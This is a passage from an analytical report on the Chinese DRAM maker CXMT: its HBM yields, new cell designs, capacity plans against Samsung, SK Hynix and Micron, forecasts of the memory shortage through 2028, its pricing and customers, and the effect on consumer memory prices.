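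Hüber reports in *20-30 % Yield* that CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese companies and plans to make only limited quantities at first. Even limited production could be worthwhile, because Chinese companies have few other ways to get HBM and will pay a lot for it. As of late November, according to Downing, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, so CXMT's HBM3E was still between sampling and early production. HBM3E is one generation behind the HBM4 that Samsung and SK Hynix supply.

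Low yields also mean that CXMT gives up more standard DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. If CXMT moved 10,000 wafers a month from G4 DDR5 to HBM, the supply of standard DRAM would fall by about 16.6 million gigabytes a month, assuming an 85% DDR5 yield. That is enough for a million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At a 24.5% yield, the same wafers would produce less than 4.8 million gigabytes of HBM, because HBM also needs more chip area per bit. CXMT's total memory output would therefore fall by at least 11.8 million gigabytes a month.

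Better HBM yields would help those buyers if the Chinese government wanted a fixed number of stacks. Raising the combined yield from 25% to 50% would let CXMT make the same number with half as many wafers and use the other half for standard DRAM. But if demand for Chinese HBM has no practical limit, better yields would make HBM more profitable, and CXMT might move more wafers to it.

### New cell designs

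CXMT is also trying to fit more memory on a wafer without printing finer lines. A conventional DRAM cell has an area of roughly 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature, because the transistor lies partly beside the capacitor. A vertical-channel transistor stands upright underneath the capacitor, which can reduce the cell to 4F², a third less area with the same lithography. This could make up for some of CXMT's lack of EUV.

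The gain for a whole chip would be smaller, because cells fill only about half of a G4 chip. Shrinking them by a third and leaving everything else unchanged would make the chip about 17% smaller and fit about 20% more chips on a wafer. According to 권 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*, Micron doubts that the design will save as much money as its supporters expect, because capacitors can be packed only so closely. CXMT replied that the comparison has to include the layout of the circuits that read and write the data. Both points could be right, since a new cell can also let engineers rearrange those circuits.

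CXMT has worked on this for several years. Tom's Hardware reported on an earlier conference paper in which the company described a working 4F² design with vertical transistors at 18 nanometres. On 30 October 2026 CXMT said it had validated engineering samples of its sixth-generation process, which uses the same kind of cell, and would send customers samples of DDR5 server modules by the end of the year. Validation means the chips have met their main performance targets on real wafers, according to 第一财经's *长鑫科技：基于4F²架构的第六代技术平台DRAM完成工程样片验证* (2026). Customers still have to test the chips before CXMT can start volume production, and the company has given no yield figure or production date.

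Samsung made a working chip with a 4F² cell in March 2026 and aims for production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026). SK Hynix is developing the design too, but told investors it would get as much as possible out of its proven 6F² cells first. CXMT has a stronger reason to hurry because it can't use EUV to keep shrinking the older design. It might be the first to sell 4F² memory, but that wouldn't affect its total output much until it had converted large parts of its factories. That is unlikely by the end of 2028, when CXMT will probably still be moving lines from G4 to G5.

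Another possibility is wafer bonding, in which a company makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then joins the two face to face. More cells fit on a wafer because they don't share it with the control circuits. But each finished product uses two wafers, so comparisons of output per wafer have to count both. The control-circuit wafer can use an older process, which makes bonding more attractive to a company with limited access to scanners.

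YMTC already makes flash memory this way, and Tom's Hardware has suggested that YMTC's experience could help CXMT join the layers in HBM. TechInsights expects bonding and vertical transistors to develop together across the DRAM industry (*The 4F² Breakthrough*, 2026). In July, Counterpoint Research listed bonding, along with vertical transistors, as a route CXMT might take, but the company hasn't announced a bonded DRAM product or a date for one.

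## Whether the added supply can end the shortage

CXMT is too small to end the shortage on its own by 2028. Wang and colleagues forecast that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together add more than two and a half times as many wafers as CXMT from 2026 to 2028, and that each of those wafers will hold more memory. They still expect DRAM to remain scarce in 2027 and possibly through 2028. Their forecast of scarcity depends mostly on how much memory AI data centres buy, which is much harder to predict than factory construction.

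### How analysts estimate the shortage

An analyst modelling the DRAM market estimates supply and demand separately. Supply starts with the number of wafers each maker can process. The analyst multiplies that by utilisation (the fraction of capacity in use) and by the number of working bits per wafer, using separate figures for HBM and standard DRAM. Demand starts with forecasts of how many AI processors, servers, phones and PCs companies will build, each multiplied by the amount of memory inside it. One common way to express the result is:

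shortfall = (demand − supply) / demand

Wang and colleagues expect a shortfall in the high single digits, in percentage terms, in 2026, growing to the low to mid-teens in 2027. They assume that factories run at more than 95% of capacity, so makers have almost no idle machines to switch on.

"Demand" in such a model means what buyers would take at some assumed price. They can't buy more memory than exists, so prices rise until enough of them give up or make do with less. A phone maker might put 8 gigabytes in a phone that would otherwise have had 12. A shortfall of 13% is therefore roughly the share of demand that high prices have to discourage, not the share of phones and PCs that go unbuilt.

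Whether the added supply ends the shortage depends heavily on how fast demand grows. Suppose buyers want 100 units of memory in 2026 and makers supply 92, a shortfall of 8%. Supply then grows by 20% in 2027, to about 110.

| Growth in demand in 2027 | Shortfall in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 15% | 4% |
| 10% | None |

The first row is close to what Wang and colleagues predict. Since phone production is shrinking, nearly all of the growth in demand would have to come from data centres. If servers and AI processors use half of all DRAM and demand from everyone else stays flat, data-centre demand would have to rise by 54% in a year. That is possible if the largest cloud companies raise their spending as much as TrendForce expects, but a modest cut in their planned spending would remove much of the shortfall.

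Supply is more predictable, because the factories that will produce memory in 2027 are already under construction. The main uncertainty is how many wafers will be used for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, which they estimate will be 12% of all wafers used for HBM worldwide. That implies a world total of about 830,000 wafers a month, more than a quarter of the world's DRAM capacity.

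### What each maker is adding

The additions in this table are Wang and colleagues' estimates, in thousands of wafers a month. The totals for the end of 2025 and 2028 are calculated from those additions and their estimates of capacity at the end of 2026.

| Maker | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | Added, 2026–28 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 265 | 85 | 70 | 80 | 235 | 500 |
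| Samsung | 705 | 15 | 50 | 110 | 175 | 880 |
| SK Hynix | 535 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 210 | 745 |
| Micron | 355 | 30 | 90 | 115 | 235 | 590 |
| Total | 1,860 | 190 | 270 | 395 | 855 | 2,715 |

CXMT and Micron add the most, with 235,000 wafers a month each. CXMT accounts for 27% of the new wafers. If each of its wafers holds two-thirds as many bits as a competitor's, it accounts for only about 20% of the added memory capacity.

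The three larger makers add just over half of their new capacity in 2028, which is one reason the shortfall can grow in 2027 even though every company is expanding. Average capacity across the four makers rises by about 12% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. Newer process nodes will add some bits per wafer, and HBM will take some away. New lines also need most of a year to reach a good yield, so much of the capacity installed in 2028 will supply buyers in 2029.

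CXMT comes closest to Micron at the end of 2026, when it is 35,000 wafers a month behind. The gap widens to 90,000 by the end of 2028 because Micron is opening new factories. Reuters's source, who said CXMT would overtake Micron by 2030, may have been comparing CXMT's plans with Micron's present size.

Buyers of phones and PCs won't get a proportionate share of this new memory. Wang and colleagues expect server DRAM and HBM to make up well over half of the DRAM market by the end of 2027. Both earn more per gigabyte than consumer memory, so suppliers have a reason to serve data centres first.

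### Why CXMT's share of the world's memory rises so slowly

Counterpoint Research expects CXMT to have 31% more wafer capacity by 2027 than it had in July 2026. It expects CXMT's bit share to rise from about 9% in July 2026 to 11% in 2028, which looks like a small gain for such a large expansion.

A company's share can rise slowly while its output grows fast, provided that its competitors are growing too. If the world's output of DRAM bits grows by 20% a year for two years, it will be 44% higher. To go from 9% of the old total to 11% of the new one, CXMT would have to increase its own output by 76%:

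1.44 × 11 / 9 = 1.76

Counterpoint doesn't break its forecast down into wafers and bits per wafer, but SemiAnalysis's wafer counts give almost the same result. CXMT's average capacity rises by about 50% between 2026 and 2028, while the combined average of its three larger competitors rises by 25%. If all four increase their bits per wafer at the same rate, CXMT's share will rise from 9% to 10.6%. The forecast can therefore be explained without assuming a setback at CXMT.

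CXMT could exceed Counterpoint's forecast by quickly converting its lines to the denser G5 process, while a large HBM programme would make it fall short. Wang and colleagues are slightly more optimistic than Counterpoint and forecast that CXMT will reach a 12% bit share as early as 2027.

Nomura's forecast seems far higher. *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung, Micron* (Liu, 2026) reports that the bank expects CXMT's share of the DRAM market to grow from about 10% to 18% by the end of 2028, when its capacity would be 550,000 wafers a month. If the other makers expand as Wang and colleagues expect, 550,000 would be about 18% of the world's wafers, so Nomura's 18% may be a share of capacity rather than of bits. For CXMT to reach 18% of bits, its output would have to roughly double relative to other makers' output. If theirs rose by 40%, CXMT's would have to nearly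 triple in about two and a half years.

### If CXMT did double its capacity

Suppose the most ambitious reading of the October reports came true and CXMT had 640,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, instead of the 500,000 that Wang and colleagues forecast. At two-thirds of its competitors' bits per wafer, the extra capacity would be worth

140,000 × 2/3 ≈ 93,000

of their wafers. On the same basis, world capacity would otherwise be about 2.77 million wafers a month. That counts CXMT's 500,000 wafers as 333,000 and includes about 225,000 from smaller makers. The extra supply would therefore be 3.4% of the world total. Leaving out the smaller makers raises it to 3.7%.

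If the world were still 13% short of memory, the added capacity would reduce the shortfall to about 10%. It would have a smaller effect on memory sold during 2028. If CXMT installed the additional machines evenly over the year, they would raise average capacity for the year by only about 2%, assuming the new lines worked well from the start.

Losing CXMT's planned growth would have about as large an effect in the other direction. In Nomura's sanctions scenario, CXMT has capacity for 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. Compared with 500,000, that would reduce world supply by about 3.6%. American export controls could therefore make the shortage noticeably worse, but they wouldn't determine whether there is one.

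A delay at the larger makers would do more damage. They plan to add capacity for 315,000 wafers a month in 2028. If they added it evenly over the year but started six months late, the world's average capacity that year would be nearly 5% lower, more than twice the difference that CXMT's extra 140,000 wafers a month would make over the same period.

Prices could fall by a larger percentage than supply grows, because many buyers need memory whatever it costs. If a 1% price cut made buyers want only 0.2% more memory, an additional 3.5% of supply would lower the price by about 16%. If it made them want 0.5% more, the price would fall by about 7%. These sensitivities are only illustrative, but in both cases prices would still be several times what they were in mid-2025, so CXMT could make memory somewhat cheaper without ending the shortage.

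### How long the shortage could last

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, has given one of the more cautious forecasts. In April 2026 it expected the chip boom to last at least through the first half of 2027 (The Financial News, *How Long Will the Unprecedented Semiconductor Boom Last?*, 2026). It said the turning point was hard to date because it would depend on whether AI became profitable and whether companies could keep raising money. By July the bank was more confident. It dismissed investors' fears that the boom had already peaked and noted that supply was still growing slowly (The Korea Times, *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns*, 2026).

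Memory companies expect the shortage to last much longer. Micron's chief executive said that supply would be far tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and the head of SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue until 2030, according to 凤凰网's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026). Chen Li-bai, chairman of the Taiwanese memory module maker Adata, has the longest forecast. He expects another decade of shortage despite new factories at Samsung and Micron, according to Udinmwen's *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (2026).

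These executives know their order books better than any outside analyst, but they also benefit when customers expect a long shortage. A cloud company that believes memory will be scarce until 2030 is more likely to sign a long contract at today's prices. Adata buys chips to resell in modules, so rising prices increase the value of the chips it already holds.

Michael Dell, who runs the computer maker Dell Technologies, has given a similar warning as a buyer of memory. In September he told investors that there was a "structural shortage" of chips that would probably be worse in 2027, according to Burke (2026), in *Dell CEO Michael Dell*. He reasoned that AI had progressed from simple language models to agents in less time than it takes to build a chip factory. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that a new memory factory takes about four years to build, so he didn't expect much new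 capacity until 2029 or 2030. A lack of memory was holding up about $95 billion of Dell Technologies' AI server orders.

Dell's estimate of four years is longer than the 28–31 months estimated for a CXMT factory, and makers are already building much of the capacity due in 2028. But a large part of that capacity won't produce much memory until 2029, so the earlier of his two dates is a reasonable estimate of when buyers will start to notice a difference.

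Dell also has an interest in predicting a shortage, because customers who fear a worse one next year have a reason to order from it now. It passes its higher costs on to customers, and its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, acknowledged that profit margins on comparable servers and storage products have widened. 李 reports in *戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样，关键组件（主要是内存和HDD）短缺可能持续5年以上* that Clarke also thinks Dell has managed its supplies better than its competitors and is taking market share from them.

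Such fears can make demand look larger than it is. Some buyers place the same order with several suppliers, or order early to build up stocks. When supply improves, they cancel the duplicates and use their stocks, and demand falls suddenly. Dell said he had looked for signs of double ordering and found none. That is some reassurance about server customers, but not about the whole market. PC makers are already stocking up for 2027, which will reduce what they need to buy next year.

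Clarke thinks the shortage of memory and hard disks could last more than five years if AI use grows as fast as he expects. By 2030 he expects 200 gigawatts of additional data-centre power and an 87-fold increase in the tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that AI models generate. He argues that past hardware booms came mainly from companies replacing old machines, while AI agents create new work for computers. Morgan Stanley's analysts, who interviewed him, noted that shortages in earlier cycles usually lasted two to four quarters. The current one began in late 2025, so it has already reached the long end of that range.

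The 87-fold growth in tokens is a poor guide to how much memory the world will need. Dell Technologies expects total computing power to grow about five-fold over roughly the same period, which would mean that each unit of computing power generates about 17 times as many tokens. Each gigabyte of memory could likewise support more tokens if AI companies use smaller models or store less data for each task. Clarke also said that shipments of traditional servers were still lower than a year earlier, partly because one new machine can replace as many as 13 old ones. Each new server holds more memory, but forecasts that assume memory demand will grow as fast as token output will probably be too high.

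### How the shortage could turn into a glut

DRAM makers decide to build factories years before they can sell the memory, and they tend to make that decision when prices are high. If demand then weakens, the factories open anyway. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, the risk of oversupply is greatest in 2028, when the four largest makers plan to add capacity for 395,000 wafers a month, more than twice the amount added in 2026.

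In a report of 26 November 2026, the Bank of Korea modelled a scenario in which companies delay AI investment, financing becomes harder to get and Chinese makers increase supply, all at the same time (홍, 2026, *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*). Memory prices would be 15% below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. South Korea's economy would grow by 3.4% in 2027, compared with 4.1% in the main forecast, and by 2.1% in 2028, compared with 3.0%.

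This is a stress test of the Korean economy, and the bank doesn't present it as the most likely outcome. The combined figure also doesn't separate the two causes of the price fall. Weaker AI investment would probably contribute much more than CXMT, since even doubling CXMT's capacity would add only 3–4% to world supply at the end of 2028.

The bank gave several reasons why AI investment could disappoint. Data-centre plans depend on revenue that AI companies haven't yet earned. In the short term, most consumers may use AI for little more than searching, summarising and translating, although the bank expects industries to find more uses for it later. Some businesses are already switching to cheaper AI services. Companies also finance some data centres through complicated arrangements that keep the debt off their balance sheets, so trouble in financial markets could quickly reduce orders for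 memory. On 30 November the bank warned again that Korea's chip industry was vulnerable to changes in American AI investment, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Chips made up almost half of the country's exports in October.

If AI companies bought fewer processors, the supply of standard DRAM could grow without any new factories. Makers could move wafers from HBM back to DDR5 and get about three times as many bits from each. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron switched 100,000 wafers a month, buyers of standard DRAM would gain slightly more memory than from an extra 140,000 wafers a month at CXMT. These three companies will be using around 730,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, so they could switch far more than 100,000. Phone and PC buyers would probably benefit more from a fall in AI spending than from anything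 CXMT can build by then.

Demand showed a few signs of weakening in the autumn of 2026. The Korean news site 아이뉴스24 reported in September that memory price rises were slowing and that some products had become cheaper, even as CXMT and YMTC gained market share. In October the bank Barclays stopped recommending Dell's shares, partly because of rising memory costs and doubts about how much businesses would spend on computers, according to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026). TrendForce still forecasts higher contract prices for the fourth quarter, so these signs suggest slower price growth more than an approaching collapse.

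Wang and colleagues think fears of a flood of Chinese DRAM are overdone for at least the next two years. CXMT has been charging nearly as much as its larger competitors and would lose a great deal of profit by starting a price war. However, Counterpoint's longer-term view suggests that CXMT will keep building even if prices fall. Counterpoint thinks a DRAM maker needs about 15% of the market to survive. Its research director MS Hwang points to Taiwan's DRAM makers, which fell below that level in 2008, couldn't pay for their next factories and ended up with about 3% of the market. Counterpoint forecasts that CXMT will still be well short of 15% in 2028.

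CXMT could also afford to continue. Its gross margin was nearly 88% in the second quarter of 2026, meaning that chips it sold for 100 yuan cost about 12 yuan to make. If prices fell by 51% and costs stayed the same, its gross margin would still be about 75%. Buyers might still not consider prices low after such a fall. A 51% drop from Counterpoint's third-quarter average of about $15 per gigabyte would bring DRAM to roughly $7.40, close to the highest price in the Omdia figures for 2015 to 2025.

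## Who buys CXMT's chips and what consumers pay

CXMT appears to sell most of its memory to Chinese companies, which pay about what they would pay Samsung. A growing share of its memory goes into servers. Some of its chips have reached phones, laptops and memory kits sold abroad, but they haven't yet made memory noticeably cheaper for consumers.

### Where the chips go

Several industry executives told Nikkei Asia that the expansion of China's memory makers would mainly serve local demand. TechRadar gave the same reason for expecting ordinary buyers to gain little from the growth forecast in October. CXMT's customers include the cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the PC maker Lenovo, and the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Honor, according to *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving* (Liu, 2026).

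In the first half of 2026, CXMT booked 63.8% of its revenue, or 95.8 billion yuan, outside mainland China, up from 36.9% a year earlier (Song, 2026, *China's CXMT Gains Global Foothold with Huawei and Xiaomi*). That figure may overstate foreign sales because it includes Hong Kong, where many customers place orders because it is a centre of the chip trade and makes foreign-currency payments easy. CXMT did not give a separate figure for Hong Kong.

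Sales outside both mainland China and Hong Kong made up only 3% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, according to Yicai. If that share held in early 2026, those sales came to about 4.5 billion yuan, and the other 91 billion yuan booked "outside the mainland" went through Hong Kong. The share is probably higher now because foreign PC makers have started buying. Even so, the jump to 63.8% in the share of revenue booked outside the mainland probably reflects where customers pay for the chips more than where they use them.

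CXMT told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that distributors accounted for 73% of its sales in the first half of 2025. A distributor in Hong Kong can sell the same chip to a phone factory in Shenzhen or a laptop assembler in Vietnam, so even a full breakdown of sales by region wouldn't identify the final users.

Some of the memory that CXMT sells to Chinese companies reaches foreign consumers. In its half-year report, CXMT describes the distribution networks of Chinese phone makers as its way into overseas markets. Transsion, for example, sells its phones mainly in Africa and other emerging markets. "Local demand" therefore includes devices sold abroad, although few are sold in the United States.

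China could easily use everything CXMT makes. The country bought about $25 billion of DRAM in 2024, more than a quarter of the world total, according to Yole Group figures that CXMT gave the exchange. Counterpoint expects CXMT to account for 11% of the world's DRAM bits in 2028. If China's share of demand stays the same, CXMT would meet less than half of the country's needs that year even if it sold every chip at home.

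Alibaba is both a customer and a shareholder of CXMT. Its cloud subsidiary's share of CXMT's reported first-half profit was about 3 billion yuan. Higher memory prices raise Alibaba's costs but also the value of its stake. There is no public sign that it gets a discount or priority in return for its investment.

### Why CXMT has no reason to undercut its rivals

In August, TrendForce relayed a Korean report that CXMT's average prices were 5–10% below those of Samsung and SK Hynix, and that its products cost more than Samsung's in some parts of China. Wang and colleagues had estimated the same gap for the first quarter, so the Korean report may have repeated their figure.

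CXMT's chips are often no cheaper than similar products from rivals. PC makers pay about the same for them as for Samsung's, according to Nikkei's sources, cited in another TrendForce item. A merchant in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, told Yicai that CXMT's products cost as much as Samsung products of the same capacity, or more. CXMT's lower average price may therefore come partly from selling a smaller share of expensive products.

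A small supplier usually cuts prices to win customers from larger ones, but that only helps if it has more chips to sell. At its second-quarter margin, CXMT makes about 88 yuan on a chip that sells for 100. Cutting the price by 10% would reduce that to 78 yuan. CXMT would then have to sell 13% more chips to earn the same amount:

88 / 78 ≈ 1.13

CXMT can't make up for a price cut by selling more chips while its factories are full. At its third-quarter revenue, a 10% cut would cost it about 12 billion yuan every three months.

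Even large customers have failed to get a better price. Huawei asked for a reduction and CXMT refused, according to a Reuters report relayed by Song. Apple hoped that a third supplier of LPDDR5X would give it leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix, but CXMT quoted prices similar to theirs or higher, according to TweakTown's *Chinese CXMT rejects Apple, leaving the company scrambling for DRAM*. Choi Jeong-ku, an analyst at Counterpoint, told 박 that buyers are now focusing on securing supply rather than negotiating the price.

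Chinese companies may even pay CXMT more because export restrictions are less likely to interrupt domestic supply. Digital Citizen's *CXMT’s 64GB Server DDR5 Memory Reportedly Costs More Than Samsung’s* offers this as one explanation for the price of a CXMT server module. The Huaqiangbei merchant thought CXMT's pricing power came mainly from the shortage and would be hard to sustain if the larger makers returned to consumer products.

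A 5–10% discount on the roughly $243 of memory in an ordinary laptop would save the buyer only $12–24 if the laptop maker passed all of it on.

### CXMT's move into servers

Servers account for 60–65% of the DRAM market, and TrendForce analyst Wang Yuqi expects their share to reach 70% by 2027, according to Yicai. If these shares are measured in bits and total supply grows by 20% over that period, the amount left for phones, PCs and everything else will barely change. For every 100 units sold today, those buyers get 35–40, and they would get 36 of the 120 sold in 2027.

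The figures CXMT gave the exchange show that it depends much more on phones than the DRAM market as a whole does. The world column uses Omdia's estimates of demand, and the CXMT columns show shares of its DDR and LPDDR revenue.

| Use | World, 2024 | CXMT, 2024 | CXMT, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other mobile devices | 35% | 76.8% | 64.4% |
| Servers | 38% | 8.4% | 23.7% |
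| PCs | 14% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Cars | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Other | About 10% | 12.5% | 9.5% |

CXMT's revenue from PC memory was only 331 million yuan in the first half of 2025, although some of the LPDDR it counts as mobile memory may have gone into thin laptops. Server revenue, which was 2.4% of the total in 2022, was growing much faster.

By July 2026, Tencent and ByteDance had finished testing CXMT's server DDR5 and CXMT was taking their orders, according to a person who spoke to Liu. Song reports that Tencent signed a contract in June worth more than 20 billion yuan over three to five years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% of CXMT's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so CXMT would need many more such contracts to fill a large part of its output.

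Smaller Chinese companies are also helping CXMT enter the server market. Liu (2026) reported in May that the module maker Powev had begun mass-producing a server module under its Sinker brand, one of several new products using Chinese DDR5 chips. Each module holds 64 gigabytes, as much memory as four ordinary laptops.

TrendForce expects servers to eventually become CXMT's largest market, and says weak phone demand has led CXMT to reduce the share of mobile memory in its output. CXMT is therefore less likely to keep filling the gap in phone and PC memory that its larger competitors left when they turned to data centres. Like them, it can respond to a fall in phone sales by making more server memory instead of cutting prices.

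### How consumers could still benefit

CXMT's chips have most clearly reached consumers through Chinese phones. The company supplies LPDDR4X to Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo, and newer LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X to Xiaomi and Transsion, according to its half-year report. In September it announced that its LPDDR6 was in mass production and that Xiaomi was using it in a new folding phone, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). A supply-chain source told Yicai that more than 30% of Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, contain CXMT memory. Others expected the figure to approach 50% soon.

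This could help buyers elsewhere, because a phone maker that uses CXMT's memory leaves more of Samsung's for other companies. Patrizio (2026) argues in *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform* that CXMT will ease demand for other suppliers' memory even if it sells only in China. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies expects a similar effect on prices, and told Chen that Chinese suppliers "do not need to flood overseas markets to create that pressure".

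The argument is sound, but the effect is small. Suppose people in China buy 200 million of these Android phones a year, each with 12 gigabytes of memory, and CXMT's share of that memory rises from 30% to 50%. That would free 480 million gigabytes a year. The world's DRAM makers shipped about 13 billion gigabytes in the third quarter of 2026, based on Counterpoint's revenue and price estimates, so the freed memory would be less than 1% of annual supply.

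CXMT's expansion might not increase the supply of memory for consumers, because CXMT has partly been replacing phone memory that its larger competitors stopped supplying. Those competitors have little reason to return to phones while servers earn them more.

CXMT's chips may also reach consumers through memory kits for desktop PCs. The Chinese brand Colorful has published test results for a 48-gigabyte DDR5 kit that uses CXMT chips, and Gigabyte announced in July that all its DDR5 motherboards support such modules, according to TrendForce. The evidence for Corsair, an American brand, is weaker. A Tom's Hardware headline, relayed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, names Corsair, HP and Dell as adopting Chinese-made DDR5, but the accompanying summary names only two brands that have started using Chinese chips in their kits, Gloway and KingBank, both of them Chinese.

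HP, Asus and Acer have begun using small amounts of CXMT's memory in a few notebooks, according to the Nikkei report relayed by TrendForce. Many large PC makers finished testing its chips around the middle of 2026, so they could buy much more if the supply were available. But CXMT was giving priority to Chinese customers such as Huawei, and PC makers struggled to secure supplies beyond the current quarter.

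PC makers seem to expect to buy more CXMT memory later. *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said CXMT had orders through the end of 2027. If so, CXMT has already sold much of the memory it will make in 2027, and a laptop maker without a contract might have to wait until 2028.

There is good evidence that Apple is interested in CXMT's memory, but no purchase has been confirmed. Apple has reportedly tested the memory. Asked about Apple in September, CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, said only that the company was open to high-quality customers worldwide. Any deal would probably cover just some of the devices Apple sells in China. Wccftech puts Apple's demand there at about 600 million gigabytes a year, enough for 50 million devices with 12 gigabytes each. That demand equals roughly an eighth of CXMT's annual shipments at its third-quarter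 rate.

CXMT would struggle to supply that much memory. Zafar (2026) reports in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* that CXMT would serve Chinese phone makers first even if Washington gave Apple an exemption. Gerke reports in *Nur für den lokalen Markt* that CXMT has also been turning foreign customers away to concentrate on its home market. Zhao's openness to foreign customers may therefore make little difference until CXMT has more capacity.

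American restrictions make some foreign companies cautious about buying from CXMT, although they don't generally prohibit it. The Pentagon's classification of CXMT as a Chinese military company mainly affects defence contracts. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 is also due to stop federal agencies from buying most electronics that contain CXMT's chips. A company such as HP or Dell would have to keep those chips out of the computers it sells to the government.

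Adding CXMT to the Entity List wouldn't in itself stop American companies from buying its chips, but a listing can still end a deal. According to Nikkei Asia, Apple was testing YMTC's flash memory for iPhones when the US government added YMTC to the list in 2022, and the listing disrupted the plan. Lee's sources say PC makers rushed to order from CXMT once they thought a listing had become less likely. They could pull back just as quickly if the risk returned.

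### What was different in 2024

Extra supply from CXMT has lowered memory prices before. A surge in DDR4 supply during 2024 pushed DRAM prices down and established CXMT as a serious threat to the three larger makers, according to Fan and Li in *China's CXMT muscles into DRAM's top tier*.

The price drop that Fan and Li describe was probably concentrated in DDR4 and came too late in 2024 to have much effect on annual averages. That would help explain why, by CXMT's own figures, the average price of its main DRAM products rose by 55% that year. Omdia estimates that the average for the whole market rose by 61%. Both increases are measured against 2023, when prices had collapsed. CXMT's average price then fell by 8.5% in the first half of 2025, even though it was selling more of the newer products that usually cost more.

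| Condition | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's main products | DDR4 and LPDDR4X, 84% of revenue | Increasingly DDR5 and LPDDR5X |
| Growth in CXMT's output | 73% more memory sold | About 31% more wafer capacity, on average over the year |
| Use of CXMT's factories | 92% | About 95% |
| Servers' share of the DRAM market | 38% | 60–65% |
| CXMT's gross margin | About 6% | Nearly 90% in the third quarter |

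CXMT cut prices in 2024 because it had to find buyers for 73% more memory in a single year, mostly older types that its competitors also had in large quantities. Its factories were almost as busy then as they are now, so it wasn't trying to fill idle machines. In 2026, buyers are waiting for its chips and the larger makers are short of capacity themselves.

CXMT had only about 3% of the world's DRAM revenue in 2024, but it could still affect prices if it concentrated on one product. If it directed most of its new capacity to PC memory, for example, the effect on PC buyers would be much larger than its share of the whole market implies. For now, server memory is more profitable for CXMT.

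DDR4 has since become scarce. CXMT began phasing out its DDR4 at the end of 2024, and the three larger makers announced in 2025 that they would gradually stop production too. Han and Li report in *CXMT deepens DDR4 retrenchment; Nanya draws interest from US cloud giants* that CXMT then decided to cut its remaining DDR4 capacity faster, despite a severe shortage. Anyone upgrading an older PC has therefore lost a source of supply that helped make memory cheap in 2024.

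### What memory costs now

The price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose from $150 in October 2025 to $550 a year later, according to Patrizio. Contract prices have risen by a similar amount. The table multiplies together TrendForce's forecasts for each quarter of 2026. Borecraft reported the second-quarter forecasts, and China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* reported those for the third quarter.

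| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast rise from the previous quarter | Price compared with the fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | About 1.9 times |
| Second | 58–63% | 3.0–3.2 times |
| Third | 13–18% | 3.4–3.8 times |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 3.7–4.3 times |

The totals are approximate because they are based on forecasts rather than the prices companies paid, and the forecasts may cover different mixes of products.

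The kit costs about $17 a gigabyte, only slightly more than the $15 that DRAM makers charged on average for all kinds of memory in the third quarter. PC chips may cost less than that average, but retailers probably can't cut prices by much unless the makers do. If CXMT doubled its capacity by 2028 and that lowered prices by 7–16%, as in the earlier examples, the kit would cost about $460–510, still more than three times its price in October 2025.

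Device makers have responded partly by charging more. Apple has raised the prices of Macs and iPads, and TweakTown attributes part of the increase to memory. Phone makers are producing fewer phones, while PC makers are stocking up on memory and trying CXMT as an additional supplier.

Weak consumer demand hasn't brought prices down, because memory makers keep moving capacity to more profitable server products. People may instead end up with less memory in their devices than they would otherwise have had. In December 2025 CXMT expected PCs designed to run AI models to move from 16 gigabytes of memory to 32 or more. At the shop prices Patrizio reports, the extra 16 gigabytes would have cost about $75 in October 2025 and $275 a year later.
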